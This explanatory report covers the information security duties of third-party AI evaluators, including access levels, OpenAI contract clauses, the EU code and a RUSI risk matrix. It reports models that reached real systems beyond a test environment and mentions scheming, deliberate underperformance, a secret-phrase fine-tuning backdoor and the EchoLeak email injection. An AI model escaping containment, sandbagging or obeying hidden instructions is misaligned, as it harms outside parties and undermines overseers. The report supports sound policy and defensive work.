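# Information security requirements for third-party AI evaluation organizations

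## What evaluators are given and what could go wrong

A third-party AI evaluator is an organization, separate from the company that builds an AI model, that tests what the model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers of the most capable models use such evaluators, often before a model's release and sometimes with its safeguards switched off. An evaluator testing an unreleased model holds logins to it, records of the tests and often some of the developer's confidential information. The evaluator's information security consists of the measures it takes to protect all this from theft, leaks and accidents. Requirements for that security come from law, voluntary standards and contracts with developers.

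### The evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures how long and difficult a task an AI agent can finish on a computer. Its website lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, and shows 27 technical and six operations staff in addition to its leadership and policy team. Its income comes from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It has taken no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free tokens, the units in which developers meter model use. METR may not stay small, because it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments in August 2026, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*, a secondary profile.

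Apollo Research looks for scheming, the covert pursuit by a model of goals its developer did not intend. It started under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that lends a project its legal status. In January 2026 it announced its change to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter, saying that a nonprofit could hardly meet the demand for its work (Apollo Research, 2026). It has since taken venture money and now also sells tools for monitoring AI agents. In May its new San Francisco office had three people, and the company was hiring there and in London (Apollo Research, *Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026).

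Irregular has been a commercial firm since Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded it in Israel in 2023 as Pattern Labs. It specializes in cybersecurity, testing whether a model can find weaknesses in software, get past defences or help a hacker. Nevo put its staff at 50 in a September 2026 interview that the Israeli business paper Globes used in *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation*. Shortly before, Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* had cited the data firm PitchBook's count of about 35. SecureBio covers biology, and OpenAI names its Virology Capabilities Test as an outside evaluation.

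Governments test models too. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a 2026 study by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert for the London defence think tank RUSI. But private organizations with a few dozen employees do much of the testing, and the same employees often handle models from several competing developers.

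OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against "self-confirmation" as a reason to use outside evaluators, because a developer that tests only its own work may see what it hopes to see. Hurel and her co-authors add that commercial pressure and the pace of development leave even well-meaning developers with blind spots. Governments and customers also give outside results more weight than a company's own assurances. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI had outside teams examine, among other things, whether the model could plan laboratory work, attack computer systems and deceive its overseers.

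### From black box to white box

Most evaluators use a model through an application programming interface (API), much as any paying programmer does. The model stays on the developer's servers. The evaluator's software sends a prompt with a credential and receives text in reply. A credential is any secret that proves the right to use a system, such as a password or token. Here it is usually an API key, a long string of characters tied to an account. These evaluators never hold the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model and that anyone with a copy could run without the developer.

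Developers have reason to limit outside evaluators' access to model weights. In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model, including the weights, and the whole model then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, where nobody could recall the copies. Hurel and colleagues treat the case as an accidental exposure.

The model that evaluators reach through the interface can still differ considerably from the public product. A reduced-safeguard model is a version without refusal training, filters or classifiers (smaller programs that screen prompts and answers). Evaluators need it because refusals can hide the capabilities they want to measure. A model that refuses to explain how to grow a virus may or may not be capable of doing so. OpenAI calls a model "helpful-only" if it answers any request, including harmful ones.

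Some evaluators also get zero data retention, under which the developer does not store the prompts or the model's answers. This keeps the evaluator's test questions out of the developer's records, and it means the evaluator may have the only lasting transcript.

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) proposed names for three depths of access.

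Access level 1 (AL1) is black-box access with minimal information. The evaluator sends prompts, reads the answers, and gets basic documentation. For example, an evaluator can give a model the same set of hacking problems with safeguards on and off, then compare the scores. Outside organizations have tested OpenAI's models for cyber and biological risk in both conditions.

AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples the evaluator chooses, and can see the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. An evaluator might fine-tune the model on harmful examples and check whether its safety training survives. Apollo Research did adversarial testing of this general kind on OpenAI's fine-tuning interface before OpenAI released it.

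AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. The evaluator can read and change the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs. Researchers can use these to train a probe, a small detector that looks for signs that a model is scoring poorly on purpose. Charnock and colleagues found that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

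The lowest level of access, AL1, is riskier than the word "minimal" suggests. Charnock and colleagues include in it helpful-only variants, snapshots from the middle of training, the option to switch off classifiers, and the raw chain of thought, which is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. An evaluator with AL1 access may therefore be able to use a model that refuses nothing. The highest level, AL3, does not require giving evaluators the weights, since a developer can provide activations through an interface instead.

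The labels are also used inconsistently. Hurel and colleagues borrow the same three levels but move the raw chain of thought up to AL2 and include full access to the weights in AL3. A contract that used the term "AL2" would therefore have to specify what that level included.

Evaluators are beginning to get more than interface access to models. In September 2026, Apollo Research argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught recent incidents that arose earlier in development, and called for evaluators with "employee-equivalent access" inside the developer. In November, it described a similar pilot at OpenAI, where six of its evaluators worked for four months across training, evaluation and internal use of models. This changes the security problem, because evaluators work with sensitive material inside the developer and much less of it has to be transferred to their own organization's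 machines.

### What there is to steal

Even without access to model weights, an evaluator has plenty worth stealing. METR (2026) sorts what it holds into four categories, from least to most sensitive.

| Category | Examples of data | Examples of credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Transcripts and results already open to the public | None given |
| Generic model access | A new, unpublished version of METR's estimates for older public models; transcripts from public models | API keys for public models |
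| Sensitive model access | Results and outputs from private models; anything that includes hidden chain of thought | API keys for hidden chain of thought, for non-public models, or for models without production safeguards |
| Highly sensitive information | Model architectures, training processes, release dates, internal incidents at developers | None given |

A thief gains nothing by stealing published material, since anyone can download it. Unpublished results about public models would offer little more than an early look at a paper. An access key to those models is worth money, however, because its holder can run them at someone else's expense. Attackers stole such a key from METR in March 2026 and used up about $600,000 in credits.

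When an evaluator has sensitive model access, a security breach can harm others too. Transcripts from an unreleased model would show a competitor how good the model is and where it fails. Charnock and colleagues warn that detailed test records can also be hazardous in themselves, since they may contain information about particular pathogens or weaknesses in a model's safeguards. A rival could also train its own model on a large enough set of outputs, a technique known as distillation.

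A stolen credential in this category is worse than a stolen transcript because it keeps working until somebody notices and revokes it, whereas a transcript is a fixed quantity of text. Charnock and colleagues raise the possibility that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and a thief with the evaluator's credential could do the same. Zero data retention may make such misuse harder to spot, since the developer would have no stored conversations to review.

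Highly sensitive information can be useful to outsiders even if it doesn't give them access to any system. A competitor that learned how a developer trains its models could try to reproduce them, and an account of an internal incident could show an attacker where the defences had failed. Even a release date can be worth money. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) warns staff against betting on public prediction markets about matters on which they may have inside knowledge.

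METR acknowledges that its scheme is a simplification. The scheme classes access to an otherwise public model with zero data retention as generic, but access to a model with its safeguards disabled, or to one that a government restricts, as sensitive. It also describes only what one nonprofit holds. A company like Irregular, which builds the environments in which models attack practice targets, must also protect the barrier between those environments and the internet.

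### Four kinds of failure

RUSI rates the risks of each type of access in a matrix and distinguishes three kinds of failure: deliberate exploitation by people, unintentional compromise, and misbehaviour by the model itself. It counts both foreign hackers and disloyal employees as deliberate exploitation, but the defences against them have so little in common that it makes sense to separate them, which gives four kinds of failure.

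Theft by an outsider commonly starts with somebody else's credentials. In August 2025, in a case that Hurel and colleagues cite, hackers stole access tokens from Salesloft, a software firm whose chatbot other companies had connected to their customer records at Salesforce. The hackers used the tokens to extract large volumes of those companies' data. Like Salesloft, an evaluator is an outside firm with standing access to other companies' systems. The useful defences are strong login checks, credentials that expire quickly and alarms for unusual use.

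None of these stops an insider who is authorized to log in. In 2025, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage over information about the data centres where Google trains its models. Most insider leaks are probably less dramatic. METR's confidentiality rules deal mainly with conversation, and include a warning to staff that even confirming that METR lacks access to a particular model reveals information by exclusion.

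The main technical defence is least privilege, the rule that each person or program gets only the access needed for its task. At METR, only the researchers on a given evaluation can prompt the model or see its outputs, and they refer to it by an animal codename. The rule also limits outsiders, since an attacker who takes over one account gets only that account's access. Least privilege is harder to maintain in an organization of 50 people, where a few engineers may have to administer everything.

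Evaluators can expose confidential data without being attacked. In May 2026 an independent security researcher told METR that a bug in its public transcript viewer gave access to unpublished data. The underlying database was meant to hold only material about non-sensitive models, but some outputs from sensitive models had been stored there by mistake. METR found no sign that attackers had taken any of the data. Keeping public and internal data on separate systems helps prevent such errors, as does a security review before anything goes online. Accidents also make theft easier. The key stolen from METR in March was on a researcher's own web server, where a faulty application had silently disabled the login check.

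The model under test is also a security risk. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models were deliberately run without cyber safeguards and reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in an outside evaluator's test environment. In August OpenAI (2026) said that two of its outside testing partners had also seen model activity go beyond the intended boundary.

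In cases like these, the victims are people who have no part in the evaluation, and the harm can occur without anyone stealing a secret. Strong passwords and discreet staff are therefore not enough to prevent it. Evaluators also need containment, which means network barriers that keep the model away from systems outside the test, and people or software that watch for a breach and can stop the run.

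A few dozen people may have access to unreleased models and records of what those models can do. In some cases, they may also control the only barrier between a model built for attack tests and the open internet. What security measures do contracts, laws or binding standards require of them? How does their security compare with that of the developers whose models they test? Could it keep out a state determined to get in?

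## What developers' contracts and published terms require

An evaluator's most detailed security duties are probably in its contract with the developer, but outsiders rarely see those contracts. OpenAI has disclosed more than most developers. In November 2025, it published what it called illustrative excerpts from its agreements with outside organizations that test models before release.

### The clauses OpenAI has published

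Two of the three excerpts call the evaluator "Supplier", OpenAI's usual word for a company that provides it with goods or services. They define OpenAI's confidential information broadly. It includes anything about OpenAI's business, technology or research that the evaluator learns through the work, as well as non-public models and their outputs, the evaluator's own work product, and the terms of the agreement.

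If an evaluator writes a new hacking problem, runs it on an unreleased model and records the score, the score is OpenAI's confidential information under these clauses. In some agreements OpenAI apparently owns the work product too, because one clause provides for OpenAI to license it back to the evaluator for research.

A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the evaluator's proposed publication date, so a launch can allow an evaluator to publish its results. But the definition also covers individual versions and snapshots of a model, and evaluators often test early snapshots or versions with reduced safeguards that are never released. Results from those tests would apparently stay confidential after the launch.

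The evaluator may use the confidential information only to do its work for OpenAI and may not share it with anyone else. It needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing its research, and the publication must not be commercial.

The security duty is much vaguer. The evaluator must take "all actions reasonably necessary" to protect confidentiality, including procedures that minimize the chance of unauthorized use or disclosure. The clauses don't specify those procedures or mention encryption, login checks, staff vetting, audits, data deletion or a deadline for reporting a breach.

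A "reasonably necessary" standard gives an evaluator no way to know beforehand whether it has done enough. One evaluator might keep its transcripts on an encrypted server that records every access, while another keeps them in a shared folder with a strong password. If someone stole the transcripts from the shared folder, the developer and the evaluator would have to argue about whether the password had been enough. However, a flexible standard can require more for a more dangerous model, and it doesn't go out of date as a fixed list would.

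The duty also covers only confidentiality, and none of the published clauses deals with containment. If a model under test escaped its environment and attacked a third party's website, the evaluator might not have disclosed any of OpenAI's information.

Under the remaining excerpt, confidentiality ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. The excerpt refers to a "Researcher" and a "Receiving Party" instead of a Supplier, so it may come from a different kind of agreement.

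A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. The exception therefore suits commercial secrets better than dangerous ones. If a helpful-only model wrote detailed instructions for growing a virus, the transcript would be just as dangerous two years later, but it might not be a trade secret.

### "Strict security measures"

The full agreements may well contain more than the excerpts. In the post that accompanied the excerpts, OpenAI said that sensitive access, such as access to helpful-only models or non-public information, requires "strict security measures". It said it keeps updating these controls as models become more capable, but did not list them.

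OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) names no security controls for evaluators. It focuses on whether test results are valid. It advises evaluators on choosing a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and memory during a test, and on checking whether the model cheated, refused or deliberately did badly. It mentions security only as a reason for leaving details out of a published report.

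The playbook shows that evaluators now have more information to protect. OpenAI gives them specific guidance on getting the strongest performance from its models. Since GPT-5, it has also let METR and Apollo Research read its models' chain of thought, which METR classes as sensitive.

In August 2026, after two outside testers reported incidents, OpenAI said it would review what it expects of testers on isolation, credentials, monitoring and incident reporting.

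### OpenAI's terms for ordinary suppliers

OpenAI sets far more specific rules for its suppliers. Its *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) has 21 sections and applies to anyone who provides OpenAI with goods, services or software. Suppliers must use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code or hardware key, in addition to a password. They must cancel a departing employee's credentials within one business day and review everyone's access at least quarterly. Their subcontractors must accept rules at least as strict.

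Suppliers must also hire an independent auditor every year. OpenAI gives a SOC 2 Type 2 report as an example of what would meet this requirement. In such a report, an accountant assesses whether an organization designed its controls properly and whether they worked over a period of time.

OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (June 2026) sets stricter requirements for subcontractors that do consulting, implementation or support work. The main differences are these.

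| Subject | Supplier measures, June 2025 | Professional services measures, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a breach | Within 48 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Staff checks | Background screening before employment, where legal | Criminal-record search covering seven years, plus strict proof of identity |
| Encryption | In storage and in transit | In storage and in transit, with a newer minimum standard for transit |
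| Repair of critical weaknesses | Within 60 days, or an explanation of the remaining risk | Within 15 days |
| Independent review | At least once a year | Periodically |
| Inspection by OpenAI | During the contract and for a year afterwards | During the contract and for a year afterwards |
| Data at the end | Deletion or return, as OpenAI chooses | Seven years' retention of confidential data, then secure disposal, unless agreed otherwise |

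Some of the ordinary supplier rules address problems that evaluators have had. For example, suppliers must keep OpenAI's data separate from other customers' data, which matters to an organization that tests models from several competitors. They must also block network traffic that isn't on a list of permitted connections, which would help contain a model if the rule were applied to a test environment.

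Even these rules don't cover everything that can go wrong in an evaluation. OpenAI defines a security incident as unauthorized access to its data, or misuse, disclosure or disruption of that data, on a supplier's systems. A model that broke into an unrelated company's server might do none of these things. The evaluator could then argue that the 48-hour deadline did not apply, although OpenAI would presumably want to know at once.

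### Do the supplier terms bind evaluators?

The main reason to think OpenAI's security measures cover evaluators is that the measures apply to any Supplier that provides services to OpenAI, and the published evaluator clauses describe the evaluator as a Supplier that performs services. An older OpenAI data processing addendum (2023) defines "Supplier" in much the same way and makes the security measures a minimum for those who sign it. OpenAI's Supplier Code of Conduct also applies to all suppliers, but it supplements their contracts and does not replace them.

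The measures may not apply to evaluators. They bind a company through its agreement with OpenAI, and none of the published evaluator clauses mentions them. The clauses protect "Confidential Information", while the measures protect "OpenAI Data", so OpenAI's lawyers may not have written the two as a set. Some of the measures would be a heavy burden for a nonprofit with a few dozen employees. Besides the annual audit, it would need round-the-clock video surveillance and intrusion detection wherever it stored OpenAI's data.

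Some evaluators have plausibly agreed to these measures, perhaps with exceptions. OpenAI has not said so publicly, and an evaluator's contract could replace the measures with weaker or stronger terms.

The professional services rules fit evaluators less well. They often refer to OpenAI's customers and those customers' systems, so OpenAI probably wrote them for firms that install its products for clients. They also forbid assigned staff to do similar work for another AI lab at the same time without OpenAI's written approval. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular all work with several developers, and a small team could hardly keep a separate group of specialists for each one.

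Under the 2023 addendum, a supplier that suffers a breach may not tell outsiders about it without OpenAI's agreement. The exceptions are law enforcement, where the law requires disclosure, and other customers whose own proprietary information was involved. METR has published accounts of its security failures. If the addendum applied to evaluators, METR would have needed OpenAI's permission to publish an account of any breach that affected OpenAI's data, and other evaluators could lose a chance to learn from the mistake.

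### Other developers' supplier terms

Microsoft's supplier security programme has similarly wide coverage. Microsoft says it applies worldwide to suppliers that handle personal data or Microsoft's confidential data, or that use AI systems in their work for the company. An evaluator that tested an unreleased Microsoft model under a supplier contract would seem to be covered. But Microsoft does not specifically mention evaluators and may use separate agreements for them.

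The programme requires suppliers in scope to undergo a yearly assessment, and Microsoft can select some of them for an independent one. The rules change often. RSM's *DPR Version 11 went live!*, a guide from an audit firm, reports that the 2025 edition added requirements for background checks and for data protection agreements with subcontractors. Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026), from a firm that carries out such assessments, counts 63 requirements in the March 2026 edition, down from 67, mostly because Microsoft had merged or refined its requirements for AI systems.

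Google has an Information Protection Addendum for its suppliers, with supplementary security standards for those that develop software or websites. Evaluators write software, but they use it to run their own tests, so it isn't clear that the supplementary standards would apply to them. As with Microsoft, there is no public confirmation that Google applies these terms to evaluators. Anthropic does not appear to publish supplier security terms, so it is unclear what it requires privately.

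### What developers say they expect

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes its members' approach to outside testing in more general terms. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) includes "security readiness" among the principles of an effective assessment. Assessors should follow strict rules for handling data, honor confidentiality agreements and control access to what they receive. Before getting privileged access, they must also show that they can handle it responsibly.

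That last condition goes beyond OpenAI's published clauses, which require an evaluator to protect information but not to prove beforehand that it can. Checking in advance is more useful to a developer than suing for breach of contract, because a lawsuit can't make a leaked transcript secret again.

The Forum does not explain how an assessor would prove its readiness. A developer might ask for an auditor's report, a completed questionnaire or just a conversation with the evaluator's head of engineering. The Forum also wants "sufficient security guarantees", particularly from assessors who receive models with fewer safeguards. It does not define "sufficient", so two members could reach opposite decisions about the same evaluator.

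This vagueness is partly deliberate. The Frontier Model Forum presents its report as an account of current and emerging practice, and notes that prescribed standards do not yet exist. It says its members still need to develop, among other things, secure environments for testing dangerous capabilities.

The Forum also recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need and protecting training data and model weights. Limiting access reduces the damage from a breach, however good the evaluator's security is. But an evaluator with too little information may miss a danger or have to take the developer's word for something it was meant to check. The Forum acknowledges that outsiders sometimes cannot repeat a developer's tests because they would need infrastructure the developer can't securely share.

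### What each developer's record shows

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, compared eight developers' arrangements for outside testing in its AI Safety Index. Much of the information came from the companies' own survey answers. The comparison covered models from that year, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so some arrangements may have changed.

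| Developer | Access given to evaluators | Developer's storage of test data | Evaluators' right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early or pre-release snapshots | None, under zero-data-retention settings | After company review, with possible cuts |
| OpenAI | Models up to helpful-only versions | None, on request and if technically feasible | With approval for pre-release tests; freely for independent tests of the released model |
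| Google DeepMind | Black-box access with safety filters off | None, though evaluators may agree to share data | Company staff write the reports |
| xAI | Models up to helpful-only or base versions | None | After company review, with possible cuts |
| Z.ai | Models up to helpful-only or base versions | None | Freely, after release |

The institute recorded only "Not Mentioned" for Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. These companies may still use outside testers, and METR lists Meta among its past partners.

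The Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight developers lists no security controls that any of them requires of its evaluators. The entries under its security heading describe how developers treat evaluators' data. Google DeepMind, for instance, protects evaluators' intellectual property by keeping no logs. This matters to evaluators because a developer that kept their test questions could train a model on them. But keeping no logs does not prevent someone from stealing the same questions and answers from the evaluator.

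The access column shows why such controls would matter. Base models and helpful-only models both lack the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. xAI reported access periods of more than five weeks, compared with two to three weeks at OpenAI and three to five at Google DeepMind. Longer access allows better tests but also gives an attacker more time to steal and use a working credential. Since xAI and Google DeepMind did not name their evaluators, outsiders can't find out who held that access or how carefully they protected it.

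### Control over publication

The terms that protect a developer's secrets also give it power over what the public learns. OpenAI's clauses require an evaluator to get permission before publishing findings about a non-public model, even findings that would not help a thief or a competitor. An evaluator that discovered a dangerous flaw before release might therefore need the developer's permission to tell anyone. This is a serious objection to such terms, because the main reason to involve outsiders is that developers may judge their own models too kindly.

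OpenAI replies that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that it tries to let evaluators publish. It cites reports that were published after its review, by METR and Irregular on GPT-5 and by Apollo Research on o1. It says that it never makes payment depend on the results of an assessment. Evaluators remain free to test a released model independently and publish their findings.

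There are good security reasons for some review before publication. An evaluator may not realize that a detail in a transcript reveals how a classifier works, and nobody can take it back once it is published. The Frontier Model Forum warns that detailed documentation of safeguards can help people exploit them.

But OpenAI's published clause goes further than this defence requires. It does not limit the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse approval, and it sets no deadline for a decision. OpenAI could delay a correct and harmless report until it was too late to affect the decision to release the model. The three published reports show that OpenAI approves some publications, including some about deception and hacking, but not how many others it refused, delayed or asked evaluators to change.

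The freedom to publish after release helps only with findings that an evaluator can reproduce on the public model. A finding that depended on switched-off safeguards, or on an early snapshot that OpenAI later replaced, would still need approval. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI also has the final say over which parts of an evaluator's work appear in its system cards, the reports it issues with new models.

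Contracts could protect secrets without giving developers this much control. For example, a contract could give the developer two weeks to remove trade secrets and hazardous details from a report, but no right to block the evaluator's conclusions. The two sides would still disagree about borderline cases, but the developer would have to explain what it wanted removed and why.

### What remains unpublished

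No developer has published a complete contract with an evaluator. OpenAI has not said what its "strict security measures" are or whether evaluators must follow its supplier rules. There is also no public record of a developer inspecting an evaluator's security under their contract, or refusing an evaluator access because its security was too weak.

Evaluators cannot easily fill these gaps because OpenAI's clauses make the terms of the agreement confidential. An evaluator can describe the precautions it takes, but it may need permission to reveal which of them its contract requires. Developers have a reasonable argument for keeping some details private, such as how they detect misuse of a particular credential. The argument for keeping a general list of controls secret seems weaker, since OpenAI already publishes one for its ordinary suppliers.

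## What laws, codes and expert guidance ask for

Public rules could set a minimum standard for evaluators' security where private contracts are vague or secret. A European Union code of practice makes security protocols a condition of an evaluator's appointment but doesn't define the protocols.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers that come with the most advanced models and could spread widely. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), describes a voluntary code, drafted by independent experts, that gives these companies one way to show that they comply. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that deals with outside evaluators.

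Under that chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a developer must have independent outside evaluators test a model in addition to its own staff. An evaluator is adequately qualified only if it has:

- significant expertise in the risk and experience in testing models;
- "appropriate internal and external information security protocols in place";
- an agreement to protect commercially confidential information, if it needs access to any.

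An evaluator must therefore have the required security in place before it can be appointed, even if it never sees a trade secret.

The code asks only for "appropriate" protocols. It lists no controls that an evaluator must have, requires no audit of them and does not specify which class of attacker they should stop. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes the protocols as "strict" in its summary of the same passage, but the code does not. The code's requirements for developers' own security are far more specific.

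Two developers could reach opposite decisions about the same evaluator and both claim to be following the code, as with the "sufficient" guarantees that the Frontier Model Forum wants. The code also doesn't specify how a developer should check an evaluator's security. It lets developers take an evaluator's word that it has enough staff but doesn't extend this to security, so they presumably have to verify that themselves.

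This discretion matters because a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator is allowed to proceed without one. It must start looking early, for instance with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If the search fails, it must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. A developer that wanted to avoid outside scrutiny could set security requirements that no small evaluator could meet, then report that nobody had qualified. Its report to the EU's AI Office must describe the access and resources it gave to outside evaluators, so officials would at least have grounds to ask questions.

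Developers could help small evaluators meet stricter security requirements by covering the cost. But the code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and a large enough subsidy might cast doubt on the evaluator's independence.

### How the code divides the work of protection

The code requires developers to give evaluators adequate access, which can include a model's activations, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. For access this deep, the developer must consider the risk to the model's security and take appropriate measures to protect the evaluation. The evaluator must have its own protocols, but the developer is responsible for securing the access it grants.

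The code's background check requirement could apply directly to an evaluator's staff. Developers must run checks on employees and contractors who might reasonably get access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control such access. The duty to give evaluators access does not override this rule. Most evaluators use only an API, so the rule probably would not cover them.

After releasing a model, developers must also give outside evaluators free access to it and to any helpful-only version. They can provide this access through an API, on their own premises or on hardware they supply. They must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants, and may set different criteria and security measures for the public model and the helpful-only version. If developers included their security expectations in these criteria, outsiders could finally compare those expectations across developers.

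The code also limits developers' power over the publication of this post-release testing, whereas OpenAI's published contract clauses leave that power open-ended. A developer may not retaliate against an evaluator for its tests or findings if the evaluator meets five conditions, including following the developer's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. That procedure may not delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing the findings would increase the danger.

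Only one of the five conditions covers data handling. It requires an evaluator that gains access to sensitive or confidential user data to collect no more than it needs, not to spread it, and to delete it as soon as the law allows. No condition requires an evaluator to protect its credentials or its own transcripts, so it could lose an API key through negligence and still meet all five. However, the protection covers only testing and publication, so a developer could presumably still sue for breach of contract.

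The code also protects evaluators' test material. In tests before release, a developer may not store or analyse the prompts and answers without the evaluator's permission. This keeps the tests valid but, like zero data retention, can make a stolen credential harder to detect. An evaluator could agree to limited monitoring to help detect one.

### State laws on audits

US states have addressed this through audits of developers. Illinois's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Act takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*,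 2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

An auditor under this law checks whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. This is different from testing a model, though one organization might do both. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the framework must cover cybersecurity, internal governance and the risks of using models inside the company. An auditor who examined these properly would learn where the developer's defences were weak, which is information a thief would want.

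Summaries of the Act describe no security standard for the auditor. LegiScan mentions rules on access and on the reporting, retention and publication of audit results. Carahsoft, a technology vendor, says the auditor must be qualified and have no financial interest in the developer. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report. Neither account mentions a duty of confidentiality. Summaries often leave out such details, so this is only weak evidence that the Act lacks one.

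The Act also exempts some information from the state's freedom of information law, so competitors cannot obtain that information by requesting it from the state. The exemption would not protect copies on the auditor's computers from hackers.

The Act may affect model evaluators more through the framework, which must also address third-party evaluations. A developer could set security requirements for evaluators in its framework, and the yearly auditor would then check whether the developer had enforced them. Nothing in the summaries suggests that a developer must include such requirements.

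Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of learning about them, according to Carahsoft. If a serious incident began at an evaluator, the 72 hours would start only when the developer found out. The deadline doesn't directly require the evaluator to tell the developer, so the contract between them would have to.

In California, SB 813 proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI developers or their models, and AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency. Enrolment would make it easier to find out who audits AI systems, but it would not show that an auditor can keep information confidential.

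### RUSI's seven risks

The RUSI study by Hurel and colleagues gives more detailed guidance. It draws on 39 experts, many of whom took part in three online workshops between October and December 2025. They included AI engineers, evaluators, security specialists and government officials, and Omer Nevo of Irregular was one of the experts. Google supported the project, though the study states that its views are not necessarily Google's. Developers and evaluators therefore helped shape guidance on how they should share responsibility.

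The study covers private evaluators of closed models but not government testers. It focuses on human malice and error, so it offers little on models that break out of a test environment.

| Risk | What happens | Example in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's answers | OpenAI's statement that DeepSeek may have distilled its models |
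| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training process to build a similar model | The charges against a former Google employee |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model itself, for instance with poisoned training data | WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals built on an open model |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets past the safeguards without changing the model | EchoLeak, a flaw that let an email with hidden instructions extract data through Microsoft's Copilot |
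| Accidental exposure | A mistake reveals sensitive material | The spread of Meta's LLaMA |
| Credential compromise | An attacker obtains an evaluator's login and uses it | The tokens stolen from Salesloft |
| Access persistence | Access stays open after it should have ended, and someone exploits it | A folder that an Anthropic contractor left open online |

The study treats an eighth item, weaponisation, as a possible result of the others. Weaponisation means using a model to cause real-world harm, for example through a cyberattack.

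Few of the examples involve evaluators. The LLaMA case comes closest, because Meta had given the model to approved outside researchers. WormGPT's creator needed no privileged access, because anyone could download the underlying model. A configuration error exposed the contractor's folder, and there was no evidence that anyone had misused its contents. Most of these types of failure have occurred somewhere in the technology industry, but the examples can't show how common they are among evaluators.

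### How the matrix rates access

Hurel and colleagues then rate how much each type of access contributes to each risk. "High" means the access is a primary mechanism for the threat and an attack would be much harder without it. "Medium" means it helps substantially, and "low" means its contribution is limited or indirect. A dash marks combinations they consider not applicable.

| Type of access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Model manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Credential compromise | Access persistence |
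|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading its internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing its internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
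| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and environment | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

An evaluator who can only send prompts can't alter the model, so the study gives no rating for model manipulation with that type of access. A successful jailbreak affects only one session and leaves the model unchanged. An evaluator with write access can change the model's internals, for example by fine-tuning it to misbehave whenever a prompt contains a secret phrase. The change lasts and affects everyone who later uses that version. The study rates this risk high, and write access is the riskiest type of access overall.

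A developer can reduce that danger by letting the evaluator fine-tune an isolated copy and then deleting it. The rating describes what write access makes possible, but the actual risk depends on whether the altered copy could reach anyone else.

Someone with query access can steal a model by collecting many of its answers and training an imitation on them, but this takes time and gives an imperfect copy. The study rates this form of model theft medium. Someone who can read the weights may be able to copy the model itself, which the study rates high.

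The ratings for accidental exposure are less favorable to evaluators. Querying a model gets a low rating, but evaluation data and results get a high one. An evaluator with only an API key soon accumulates transcripts and scores, so even the shallowest access creates records that the study rates as easy to expose by accident. METR's faulty transcript viewer is an example.

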